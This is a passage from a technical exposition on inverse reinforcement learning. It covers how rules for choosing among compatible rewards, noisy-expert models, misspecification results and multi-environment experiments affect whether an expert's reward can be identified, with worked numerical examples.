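The sum of the gaps is the sum of (1 − c_j)R_j over the three states j, where c_j is the total of column j. The totals are 0.3, 1 and 1.7, so without a penalty and with R_max = 1, the program sets R1 to 1 and R3 to −1. R2 does not affect the objective.

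Suppose the observer estimates the middle probability in the last row as 0.29 or 0.31, with a matching change in the probability next to it. At 0.29, the reward (1, 1, −1) has a total gap of 1.42 and (1, −1, −1) has 1.40. At 0.31, the totals are 1.38 and 1.40. A change of 0.02 in one probability thus changes the selected reward for state 2 from 1, the same as state 1, to −1, the same as state 3.

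| Rule | Estimate 0.29 | Estimate 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program, no penalty | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Linear program, λ = 0.05 | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Shortest reward with all gaps at least 1 | multiple of (4, 1, −5) | multiple of (4, 1, −5) |

If the true probability is 0.29 and the observer tries a2 a thousand times in each state, the unpenalised program returns the wrong one of these two rewards in about a third of datasets. Every reward in the table makes the expert's policy strictly optimal, so the problem is well inside Regime 3 and the jump is not caused by its boundary. The jump matters when, for instance, the observer wants to know whether the expert would choose state 1 over state 2 if it could go directly to either.

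The jump occurs because the solution of a linear program is normally a corner of the set of permitted rewards, and a small change in the data can make another corner slightly better. A point between corners is never the only solution. The penalty does not prevent jumps. With λ = 0.05, R2 is 0 when c₂ is between 0.95 and 1.05, and it jumps to 1 or −1 outside this range. The support-vector method of Komanduru and Honorio also solves a linear program and can jump for the same reason, although in this example it returns a multiple of (1, 0, −2) for both estimates.

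A rule with a curved penalty avoids the problem. Suppose the observer chooses the reward with the smallest Euclidean norm for which every gap is at least 1. This reward is a multiple of the point of the convex hull closest to the origin, and it makes the expert's policy strictly optimal throughout Regime 3. The closest point is unique and moves continuously with the constraint vectors. In the example it lies on the edge between the vectors for states 1 and 2, so the change in the vector for state 3 does not move it.

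Near Regime 2, the closest point shrinks smoothly to zero, but the reward scaled to have gaps of 1 grows without limit, and its direction can still change abruptly. No rule for choosing a reward can give a stable, non-constant answer at a boundary where the non-constant rewards disappear.

### Priors and averages

An observer can also choose a reward by averaging. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and updates it with the expert's behaviour. If the expert is exactly optimal, the update simply removes the incompatible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that the policy with the smallest average loss over the remaining rewards is the optimal policy for their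 mean. This holds even in a new environment, because a policy's return is a linear function of the reward.

The result depends on the prior, and a neutral prior is hard to find. A uniform distribution over all rewards does not exist, because rewards can be arbitrarily large and equal weights on all of them would add up to infinity. The common substitute gives equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others.

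In the two-room example with γ = 0.9, suppose we draw the four entries of a state-action reward independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. Always going right is then optimal with a probability of about 34%, and so is always going left. Changing rooms at every step is optimal with a probability of about 29%, and staying put in both rooms with a probability of only 3%. An agent stays put in both rooms only if staying is worth almost the same in each, since otherwise it would move to the better room and remain there. Before seeing any behaviour, an observer with this prior considers staying put in both rooms about a tenth as likely as either always going right or always going left.

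Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that limits the values V and the penalties A instead of the reward's entries, and adjusts the limits so that every deterministic policy has the same probability. They use it as a tool for averaging and do not claim that experts' rewards follow such a distribution. A prior that gives every deterministic policy the same probability in one environment may not do so in another. Whether the new prior is more neutral than the old one therefore depends on what the observer wants to be neutral about. Someone who believes that rewards come first and behaviour follows from them could accept the 3% as correct.

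The average, called the reward centroid, has a simple formula. V ranges over a box centred on zero, so the terms V(i) − γP_a(i)V average to zero. The penalty A is zero for the expert's action and ranges from 0 to some limit C for every other action, where it averages C/2. The centroid is thus 0 for the expert's action and −C/2 for all others. Adding C/2 and then dividing by C/2 gives a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all others.

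This is the copying reward. In states the expert never visits, every action receives 1/k, so an agent with this reward will tend to return to states the expert visited and repeat the expert's actions there. Otherwise, averaging over all compatible state-action rewards leads back to imitation. Lazzati and Metelli observe the same in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where the new environment reversed the effects of the arrow actions. The centroid's optimal policy replayed the expert's actions much as a policy designed to mimic the expert did.

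Errors in the transition probabilities do not affect the centroid, because it does not depend on them. To recover it, the observer only has to see each visited state once. If the expert visits 30 states and reaches the rarest of them in one trajectory out of a hundred, 640 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability. But because the centroid does not depend on the environment, it cannot distinguish an expert who wants to be in the right room from one who likes pressing "go right". An average over state-only rewards would depend on the environment, but it would also jump at the boundary between Regimes 3 and 1, where the set being averaged shrinks to only constants.

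### Simple rewards

Another approach assumes that the true reward is simple in some specified sense. Shehab and colleagues take this approach for rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is greatest. In their setting, the expert chooses actions noisily according to a known rule, so the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, with a potential that can change at each step.

Their first criterion is the number of times the reward changes, and they look for a compatible reward with the fewest changes. A greedy method solves this problem exactly, although problems of this kind are usually hard. It starts at the last step and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single unchanging reward explains the expert's policy throughout, then records a change and starts a new interval. This works because events after an interval do not affect whether one reward can explain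 the policy within it. If the later values change, adding the same potential at every step of the interval compensates for the change.

The other criterion is the number of features. Shehab and colleagues write the reward at each time step as a weighted sum of unknown functions of state and action, and minimise the number of functions. This number is the rank of a table of rewards with one column per time step. Minimising rank is hard in general, so they solve an easier convex approximation.

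These criteria can be informative. If a commuter's preferences change only once or twice a year, an explanation with a different reward every day is wrong even if it fits perfectly. But small errors can sharply increase the number of changes. When the observer estimates the policy from data, such errors will usually leave no unchanging reward that fits exactly. Metelli and colleagues' example with rewards that may not vary over time shows the same sensitivity to errors in the transition probabilities. Shehab and colleagues therefore relax the exact-fit requirement to allow for sampling errors. Their greedy method also picks an arbitrary reward whenever several explain the same interval, so the choice of reward remains partly arbitrary.

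### Choosing for a purpose

None of these rules depends on what the observer will do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues' test does, but it shows only whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much it matters. They describe a use by a set of options and a loss, which depends on the option chosen and on the true reward. For example, when the use is planning, the options are policies and the loss is how far a policy's return falls short of the optimal return. The observer then chooses the option whose largest loss over all compatible rewards is smallest.

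*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Perhaps this driver always drives fast, or perhaps the driver breaks the limit only when late. For a day when the driver is not late, the first explanation predicts 100 km/h and the second predicts 50. A prediction of 75 km/h has the smallest worst-case error, although neither explanation supports it. The best reward for a given use may therefore lie outside the feasible set, whereas every other rule in this section selects only rewards inside it.

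The same reasoning applies to comparisons between two policies. Each compatible reward gives a difference between their returns. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, and that error is half the distance between those two values.

Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that use. It is large in the two rooms with swapped controls. Suppose the agent starts in the right room, γ = 0.9, and the observer considers only the true reward and the copying reward. Always pressing "go right" is optimal under the copying reward but loses 9 under the true one. Staying in the right room by pressing "go left" is optimal under the true reward but loses 10 under the copying one. Changing rooms at every step gives the smallest worst-case loss, about 4.7 under either reward. The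 maximum return is 10, so the observer can guarantee only about half of it. Considering more of the compatible rewards cannot improve this guarantee.

This result is more useful than a confident answer from an arbitrary reward, because the observer learns in advance that the demonstrations are not enough for the task. Preparing for the worst reward has drawbacks, which Lazzati and Metelli themselves point out in their paper on centroids. It can be too cautious when that reward is implausible. The worst case also depends on how the observer bounds the rewards, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one bound to another. For planning, finding the worst reward is a hard computational problem in general.

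The choice of reward also depends on its intended use. An observer who wants to predict the driver's speed and to compare two routes needs a separate reward for each task, because a single reward can at best match the one chosen for each task and usually does worse. If even the best choice has too large a worst-case loss, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or, where that is impossible, accepting a weaker guarantee.

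## Assuming that the expert chooses noisily

An observer can replace the selection rule with an assumption about the expert's mistakes, namely that the expert makes a mistake less often when it loses more expected return. The frequency of a mistake then measures how much return it loses.

### The entropy-regularised expert

Most work uses one particular model of such mistakes. The expert maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus at every step, which is a positive number λ times the entropy of its action probabilities:

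H(i) = −Σ_a π(a|i) log π(a|i).

The entropy is zero if the expert always plays the same action in state i, and it reaches its maximum, log k, if the expert plays all k actions equally often. The number λ is the temperature. When λ is large, the expert acts almost at random, and as λ approaches zero, the expert's behavior approaches exact optimality.

Let V(i) be the largest total the expert can expect from state i, bonuses included, and let Q(i, a) = r(i, a) + γP_a(i)V. In state i the expert chooses the probabilities m(a) that maximise Σ_a m(a)(Q(i, a) − λ log m(a)). The solution is

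π(a|i) = exp((Q(i, a) − V(i))/λ), with V(i) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(i, a)/λ).

To check this, substituting V(i) + λ log π(a|i) for Q(i, a) in the sum gives V(i) − λ Σ_a m(a) log(m(a)/π(a|i)). The sum over a is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much m differs from π and is positive unless they are equal. So π is the only best choice.

The odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in their Q-values, divided by λ. In the two rooms, the reward is 1 per step in the right room and γ = 0.9. Both rooms offer the same moves, so the right room is worth exactly 1 more than the left. Going right therefore has a Q-value 0.9 higher than going left. At λ = 1 the odds of going right are e^0.9 ≈ 2.46, so the agent goes right 71% of the time in either room.

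### The compatible rewards

Suppose that a policy π plays every action in every state with positive probability. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards under which an entropy-regularised expert plays π are exactly

r(i, a) = λ log π(a|i) + v(i) − γ P_a(i) v,

where v is any function of the state. The expert's value function, bonuses included, is then v.

One half of the proof assumes that an expert with reward r plays π. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives λ log π(a|i) = r(i, a) + γP_a(i)V − V(i), and solving for r gives the formula with v = V.

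For the other half, choose any v and define r by the formula. Then r(i, a) + γP_a(i)v equals v(i) + λ log π(a|i). Using these numbers as Q-values in the equation for V returns v(i), because the action probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the expert's equation, and we only have to show that nothing else does. Suppose V is another solution, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting the formula for r gives

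exp(g(i)) = Σ_a π(a|i) exp(γ P_a(i) g).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of terms that are at most exp(γ max g). So in the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ max g, and max g cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, min g cannot be negative. Therefore g is zero everywhere, so V = v and the choice rule returns π.

This is the explicit formula for exactly optimal experts, with the penalty A(i, a) replaced by −λ log π(a|i). In that formula an unplayed action could have any nonnegative penalty, but here the policy determines every penalty and only v remains free. On the 16-by-16 grid with five actions, that leaves 256 free numbers and no inequality constraints.

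A compatible reward always exists, because v = 0 gives the reward λ log π(a|i). If the reward is degenerate, the expert can gain nothing except entropy, so it plays all actions equally often. Every other policy that plays all actions therefore has only non-degenerate compatible rewards.

The feasible set also changes continuously, since for a fixed v the reward is continuous in the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Under exact optimality, a slip that occurs once in a million visits makes the feasible set change abruptly. When the expert chooses noisily, the same slip only gives that action a reward of −13.8λ when v = 0.

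The reward with v = 0 is a graded copying reward, since actions the expert plays more often earn a higher reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods assume that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that v is constant, and hence that the expert ignores the future.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that using λ log π as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment, so v doesn't matter there. For a new environment, the observer needs a further assumption or more data, such as the same expert's behaviour under a second discount factor.

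### State-only rewards and the transition graph

One such assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. The formula must then give the same number for every action in a state. With a1 as an arbitrary reference action, this requires

λ log(π(a1|i)/π(a|i)) = γ (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) v for every state i and action a.

The expression on the right now has to equal a number that the observer can measure, whereas for an exactly optimal expert it only had to be nonnegative. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists exactly when these n(k − 1) equations have a solution v.

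In the two rooms, both equations give v(right) − v(left) = 1, and the inferred reward is 1 higher in the right room than in the left. An exactly optimal agent's behavior would reveal only the sign of this difference. For a noisy watchman who changes rooms 71% of the time, one equation gives 1 and the other −1, so no state-only reward explains his behavior.

Sampling errors create smaller contradictions of the same kind. If an observer estimates the log odds of going right as 0.88 in one room and 0.94 in the other, no state-only reward fits both estimates exactly. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which here sets the difference to 0.91/0.9 ≈ 1.01. Small errors can therefore rule out an exact solution, as in Regime 2, but they barely change the least-squares solution.

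If a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant if and only if the constant functions are the only functions v for which, in each state i, P_a(i)v is the same for all actions a. For deterministic moves, Cao and colleagues turn this into a condition on the transition graph, correcting and extending a 2018 result by Fu, Luo and Levine. Two states are linked if the agent can move to either one from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The same holds for random moves if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition distributions as it has possible next states.

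A grid where the agent can stay in place meets the condition, because each cell leads both to itself and to its neighbours. A knight on a chessboard does not, because every move takes it to a square of the opposite colour, so it never chooses between a black square and a white one. At γ = 0.9, for example, adding 9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 10 from the reward of every white one leaves the knight's choice probabilities unchanged.

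Assuming noise also removes the regimes from the three-state example. With an exactly optimal expert, the problem passed through all three regimes as t fell from 0.01 to −0.01. An entropy-regularised expert with the reward (1, 1, 0), λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 plays a1 in 52%, 50% and 48% of visits to states 1 and 2 at t = 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and in about 83% of visits to state 3. The equations have full rank at all three values of t, so the observer recovers the same reward each time. If the observer knows the transition probabilities, 10,000 visits to each state are enough to estimate the difference between the rewards of states 1 and 3, which is 1, to within about 0.02.

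If a task has a fixed end and its reward does not change over time, the expert's choices can reveal the reward even when it depends on the action. At the last step, the expert's odds reflect only immediate rewards, if the task has no separate terminal reward. One step earlier, they also reflect how the possible next states compare. The change in the odds between the two steps isolates that comparison, which is exactly the information about v that cannot be recovered from a never-ending task.

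Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) analysed this case for deterministic moves, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. If the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, a task of d + 1 steps is long enough to identify the reward up to a constant. From a corner of the 16-by-16 grid, that is 31 steps. If the agent cannot stay put but can return to its start by loops of R and R′ moves, where R and R′ have no common factor, d + RR′ steps are enough. The knight again does not meet this condition, because all its loops have even length.

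### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists derived the same equations from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent is exactly optimal, but every action carries a random extra payoff at each step that the agent sees and the observer does not. If these shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale λ, the agent's choice probabilities are the same exponentials as above. The choices look noisy because the observer can't see the shocks, not because the agent makes mistakes. The classic application is John Rust's 1987 study of when Harold Zurcher, who maintained a fleet of city buses, replaced their engines.

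The identification problem is also the same. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that even a researcher who knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks still has to fix the payoffs of one reference action. This means fixing one number per state, which is as many numbers as v contains.

Rust's solution was to set the reward of a reference action to zero in every state. If a0 is that action, the formula gives

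v(i) − γ P_a0(i) v = −λ log π(a0|i),

which is n equations with exactly one solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows a wider choice of normalisations. The observer may fix any weighted average of the rewards in each state, for example because records of average outcomes under standard medical care are available.

The normalisation determines whether the resulting reward is right. In the two-room example, suppose the observer sets the reward for going left to zero. The equations then make v equal in both rooms and give going right a reward of 0.9 everywhere. This reward is unique, but it is a multiple of the copying reward. The normalisation was false, because the true reward for going left is 1 in the right room and 0 in the left. No behaviour in this environment could have revealed the error.

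### Rare actions

Estimating the reward requires the logarithm of each action's probability, so a small relative error ε in the probability causes an error of about λε in the reward. An action with probability 0.01 appears about 10 times in 1,000 visits to a state, give or take 3, so the relative error is about 30% and the error in the reward is about 0.3λ. In general, the error in the reward is close to λ/√(Np) for an action with probability p after N visits.

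The expert plays worse actions less often. It plays an action that is worse by 10λ about once for every 22,000 times it plays the best one. Measuring how much worse this action is to within 0.3λ takes about ten appearances, so about 220,000 visits to the state. Each further λ of loss multiplies the required number of visits by e ≈ 2.7.

The same agent in the two rooms becomes harder to learn from as its temperature falls:

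| Temperature λ | Share of visits in which the agent goes left | Visits needed for ten such moves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 35 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 910 |
| 0.1 | 0.012% | 81,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000015% | 657 million |

If an action never appears, its estimated probability is zero and its estimated reward is minus infinity. In practice, observers replace very small estimates with a fixed minimum, which then determines the estimated penalty for the action. A more cautious observer would infer only an inequality. After 1,000 visits with no move to the left, the probability of going left is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so going left is worse by at least 5.8λ. At λ = 0.05 this bound is 0.29, while the true gap is 0.9. For a fixed number of visits, the bound approaches zero as λ does, leaving only the inequalities that an exactly optimal expert would give. The observer needs more and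 more data to estimate the gap as λ shrinks, so the problem becomes ill-posed gradually.

The temperature λ is not identifiable either. Behaviour depends on r and λ only through r/λ, so an expert with doubled rewards and a doubled temperature acts in the same way. Assuming the wrong λ only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which does little harm unless the observer wants to compare the strength of two people's preferences.

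### How much data the estimates need

Three recent works give guarantees for finite records. They differ in how they deal with v.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* selects the compatible reward with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the expert visits it. The method first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood from one long record, then solves a least-squares problem for v. The paper bounds the error of the reward by the error of the policy estimate, with high probability, and shows how the bound depends on the temperature, the number of observations and the complexity of the policy class. It also covers unknown transition probabilities, whose approximation adds further error terms.

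The selected reward is unique, but it may differ from the expert's. The next table, computed for λ = 1, lists four rewards that all make the agent go right 71% of the time in both rooms. The last column shows how the agent would behave under each reward if someone swapped the two controls.

| Reward | Left room: "go left", "go right" | Right room: "go left", "go right" | Predicted share of "go right" after the swap |
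|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | −1.24, −0.34 | −1.24, −0.34 | 71% |
| Reward for "go left" set to 0 | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.9 | 71% |
| Smallest mean square | −0.67, −0.17 | −0.22, 0.27 | 52% |
| True reward | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 29% |

The least-squares reward attributes the behavior almost equally to a liking for the right room and a liking for the button. It wrongly predicts that the agent will press the two buttons about equally often after the swap.

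*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts from a normalisation and reduces the rest of the problem to classification and regression. The classifier predicts the expert's action from the state, and any classifier can be used. The observer then computes the Q-function of a reference policy, with log π as the reward, by a series of regressions. Subtracting the reference policy's average Q-value in each state from this Q-function gives the normalised reward. The error bound adds the errors of the two stages and multiplies the classifier's error by 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability of any action. This factor is 10 for p = 0.01 and about 150 for p = 1/22,000.

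Simulations with 100 random seeds compared this method with an earlier one, DeepPQR, which learns the value function only from appearances of the reference action. With 2,500 recorded trajectories, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced those appearances from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. In a further experiment, adding a second record of 5,000 trajectories that showed outcomes but no actions lowered the error from 0.44 to 0.21, because outcomes give direct evidence about the level of the reward and the expert's choices do not.

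*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, in tasks of fixed length. Earlier bounds on how poorly the inferred reward explains the behaviour shrank like 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. The paper proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the fitted policy exceeds its minimum by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, so halving the excess takes twice as many trajectories instead of four times as many. The squared error in the feature weights also shrinks like 1/n, and in the deterministic case no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The norm used to measure this error gives little weight to combinations of features that hardly affect behaviour, so the weights on those combinations may still be inaccurate.

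### When the model of the mistakes is false

All these guarantees for the reward depend on the exponential rule, and people probably don't follow it exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Skalse and Abate, states that the standard models are well known to be wrong in most applications. Their later work explains that people seem to discount hyperbolically, putting extra weight on immediate rewards, and tend to avoid risk. Tests can also distinguish human data from data that the standard models generate.

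A small departure from the rule can cause large errors in the inferred values. Suppose an expert on the grid takes the right action 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four actions uniformly at random. One of these delays the expert by a step, and another sends it over a cliff. Because each appears in 0.25% of visits, the observer infers that both are worse than the right action by λ log(0.99/0.0025) ≈ 6λ. If going over the cliff is really worse by 100λ, the observer underestimates the difference by about 94λ.

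Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether small departures can always be this harmful. They describe a behavioural model as a function f that assigns a policy to every reward. The observer assumes f, while the expert follows another function g. To compare rewards, they use the distance introduced earlier, on which opposite rewards are 1 apart. Policies can be compared by ordinary Euclidean distance. The theorem needs three definitions:

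- g is a δ-perturbation of f if the two functions differ but, for every reward, their policies are at most δ apart.
- f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one, both when the expert follows f and when it follows any δ-perturbation that produces only policies f can produce.
- f is ε/δ-separating if any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart.

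Skalse and Abate prove that a model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if and only if it is ε/δ-separating. They then prove that if the observer admits all rewards of some fixed Euclidean length, no continuous f is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. This covers the entropy-regularised expert, which is a continuous model. However small the permitted departure from that model, some expert within that range leads the observer to infer a reward almost opposite to the true one.

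The proof uses rewards close to zero. In the two rooms at λ = 1, an agent who receives 0.001 per step in the right room goes right in 50.02% of visits, and an agent who loses 0.001 there goes right in 49.98%. The two rewards are opposites, so their distance is 1. A habit that shifts choices by less than 0.05 percentage points would make one agent behave like the other. Even without such a habit, an observer would need about 20 million visits to a room to tell the two agents apart.

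One could object that such an agent hardly cares where it is. Mistaking its preference reduces its total discounted reward by at most about 0.01, in its own units. The distance does not reflect this because it first scales every reward to the same size. Skalse and Abate say that rewards so close to zero are unlikely, but they show that excluding small rewards does not solve the problem. Adding the same large shaping term to both tiny rewards makes them long vectors and leaves the agents' behaviour as similar as before.

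The remedy is to measure the size of a reward after removing its shaping part. Suppose the observer knows that this size lies between two fixed positive multiples of λ. Then for every ε there is some δ for which the entropy-regularised model is ε/δ-separating. Up to shaping, the pairs of such rewards that are at least ε apart form a closed and bounded set. The distance between the two policies is continuous on this set, and it is never zero because experts with the same policy have rewards that differ only by shaping. The distance therefore has a positive minimum.

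If the state-only rewards of the two rooms differ by at least 0.1λ, an agent who prefers the right room goes right in at least 52.2% of visits, and one who prefers the left room goes right in at most 47.8%. For one agent to look like the other, its choice frequencies would have to depart from the noise model by more than 4 percentage points in both rooms.

The upper limit is as necessary as the lower one. Without it, the set includes experts who almost never make mistakes, and the cliff example shows that a small departure is then enough to misjudge a penalty. The robust range covers experts who are neither nearly indifferent between actions nor nearly free of mistakes. Even there, the tolerated departure δ can be very small, since an action that is 10λ worse than the best one has a probability below 0.005%.

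Skalse and Abate also examine errors in the model's parameters. A wrong temperature is harmless, as above, but if the observer's discount factor differs from the expert's, however slightly, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which Skalse and Abate describe as nearly orthogonal. Shaping is again the cause. If the observer assumes 0.9 and the expert's factor is 0.901, a potential of 1,000 in the left room makes the inferred reward favour that room, although the true reward is 1 per step in the right room.

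That example also needs a reward a thousand times larger than the real one. Restricting the rewards helps again: with state-only rewards, an observer who assumes 0.9 when the truth is 0.95 infers a difference of 1.06 between the rooms instead of 1. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions can remove some of their negative results, but point out that the true reward must then satisfy the restriction. The watchman's does not, so an observer who imposed the restriction would infer the wrong reward for him.

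Their results are also worst cases over all rewards and all departures, so they leave open how large the error is for a typical expert. Skalse and Abate report experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan derive bounds that are more favourable than the worst case, but many require a strongly log-concave likelihood, and Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown when this holds. The bounds also assume a single best-fitting reward, which shaping normally rules out.

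A false model matters less if the observer only wants to imitate the expert. The guarantees in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* hold even if none of the allowed rewards explains the expert's behaviour, because they concern the best fit to that behaviour that those rewards can give.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn the behavioural model from the same data as the reward. An expert who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative, and the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the expert makes decisions that does not come from observing its choices.

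## Combining several environments or discount factors

An observer can also narrow the set of compatible rewards by collecting new data instead of adding assumptions. More records from the same environment do not help much, because many rewards are compatible with even the expert's complete policy. The observer needs to see an expert with the same reward act under different transition dynamics or with a different discount factor.

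### Bisection with an exactly optimal expert

Suppose the expert is exactly optimal and its reward depends only on the state. Each environment then gives its own Ng–Russell inequalities, and the reward must satisfy all of them. Each new environment can therefore shrink the cone of possible rewards. An observer who designs the environments can halve the remaining uncertainty with each one.

Consider an example with three states and the reward (1, ρ, 0), where ρ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The agent can never leave states 1 and 3. In state 2 it can stay or gamble, and gambling leads to state 1 with probability p and to state 3 otherwise. Staying forever gives a reward of ρ per step, and gambling gives an average reward of p per step from the next step on. The expert therefore stays if ρ is above p and gambles if ρ is below p. The Ng–Russell condition is R2 ≥ pR1 + (1 − p)R3 for an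 expert that stays, and the inequality is reversed for one that gambles.

The observer starts with p = 0.5 and then always sets p to the middle of the remaining interval. If ρ is 0.3, the search goes like this:

| Environment | p | Expert's choice in state 2 | Remaining interval for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |
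| 4 | 0.3125 | gamble | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 10 | 0.2998 | stay | 0.2998 to 0.3008 |

Ten environments reduce the interval to 1/1024 of its original width. The observer does not have to know in advance that state 1 is better than state 3, because if the expert stays at one value of p and gambles at a higher one, the two inequalities together imply R1 ≥ R3.

The most informative environments are those in which the expert is nearly indifferent, so they are also the most sensitive to error. In the tenth environment, an error of 0.0002 in p would reverse the expert's choice. Mistakes are therefore likely late in the search, but they change the result only slightly. An early mistake is unlikely but would make the result badly wrong. If the expert stays by mistake in the first environment, the observer concludes that ρ is at least 0.5. The expert then gambles in all nine later environments, so the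 search places ρ between 0.5 and 0.501, and no observation contradicts this. Repeating the first environment would expose the mistake.

### What an experimenter can learn

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) extends this search to any number of states, for an experimenter who can set all the transition probabilities. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the expert either stay or move to the other state of the pair. Each environment eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, so with 256 states, eight environments find a best state and eight more find a worst one. In every other state, the expert then chooses between staying and a gamble on the best and worst states. The experimenter can bisect the possible rewards of all 254 states at once, so ten more environments are enough to place every reward to within 0.001 on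 a scale from worst to best. The total is 26 environments, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

The experimenter cannot determine the reward's scale or additive constant, which Amin and Singh regard as harmless. The experimenter also cannot rule out a constant reward, so their guarantee covers only experts whose reward is not constant.

Few experimenters control every transition probability, so Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing from a fixed list of environments. The rule always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of compatible rewards. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They tested their methods on 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With the best single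 maze they tried, the largest error in any cell was still above 5.

Amin and Singh then wrote *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) with Nan Jiang, about an agent that acts for a human in one task after another. Whenever the agent's behaviour is suboptimal by the human's standards, the human is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour, and the agent tries to keep the number of surprises low. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2017 paper shows that the agent can identify the reward if it chooses the tasks, and bounds the number of mistakes if an adversary chooses them.

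An agent that rarely surprises the human may still not know the reward. If every task in the three-state example has p = 0.9, an agent that believes ρ is 0.5 never surprises a human whose ρ is 0.3, and the agent learns only that ρ is at most 0.9.

### Two experts who choose noisily

For an entropy-regularised expert, one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping, so only the value function remains free. Cao and colleagues show how a second expert can pin it down. Suppose both experts have the reward r and the temperature λ, but different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ or different transition probabilities P and P′. Their policies π₁ and π₂ and their value functions v₁ and v₂ give two expressions for the same reward:

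r(i, a) = λ log π₁(a|i) + v₁(i) − γ₁P_a(i)v₁ = λ log π₂(a|i) + v₂(i) − γ₂P′_a(i)v₂.

Moving the observable terms to one side gives

λ log(π₂(a|i)/π₁(a|i)) = [v₁(i) − γ₁P_a(i)v₁] − [v₂(i) − γ₂P′_a(i)v₂].

This is a linear system with nk equations and 2n unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy w₁(i) − γ₁P_a(i)w₁ = w₂(i) − γ₂P′_a(i)w₂ for every state and action. Such a pair describes a reward change that is potential shaping in both environments, so it changes neither expert's policy. Some pairs of constant functions always satisfy this equation. If they are the only solutions, the system determines v₁, and therefore r, up to a constant.

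In the two-room example, the system reduces to two equations. The agent's odds of going right are the same in both rooms, so its reward must be, up to a constant, an amount h for being in the right room plus an amount b for pressing "go right". At λ = 1, the logarithm of these odds is b + γh. With γ = 0.9, the agent goes right 71% of the time, so b + 0.9h = 0.9. This equation holds whether the agent is rewarded only for being in the right room (h = 1, b = 0) or only for pressing the button (h = 0, b = 0.9). If a second agent with the same reward and γ = 0.5 goes right 62% of the time, then b + 0.5h = 0.5. Only h = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both equations.

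Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, using exact policies. With one expert, a numerical search found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. Adding a second expert, with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, allowed them to recover the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error.

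### Rank conditions

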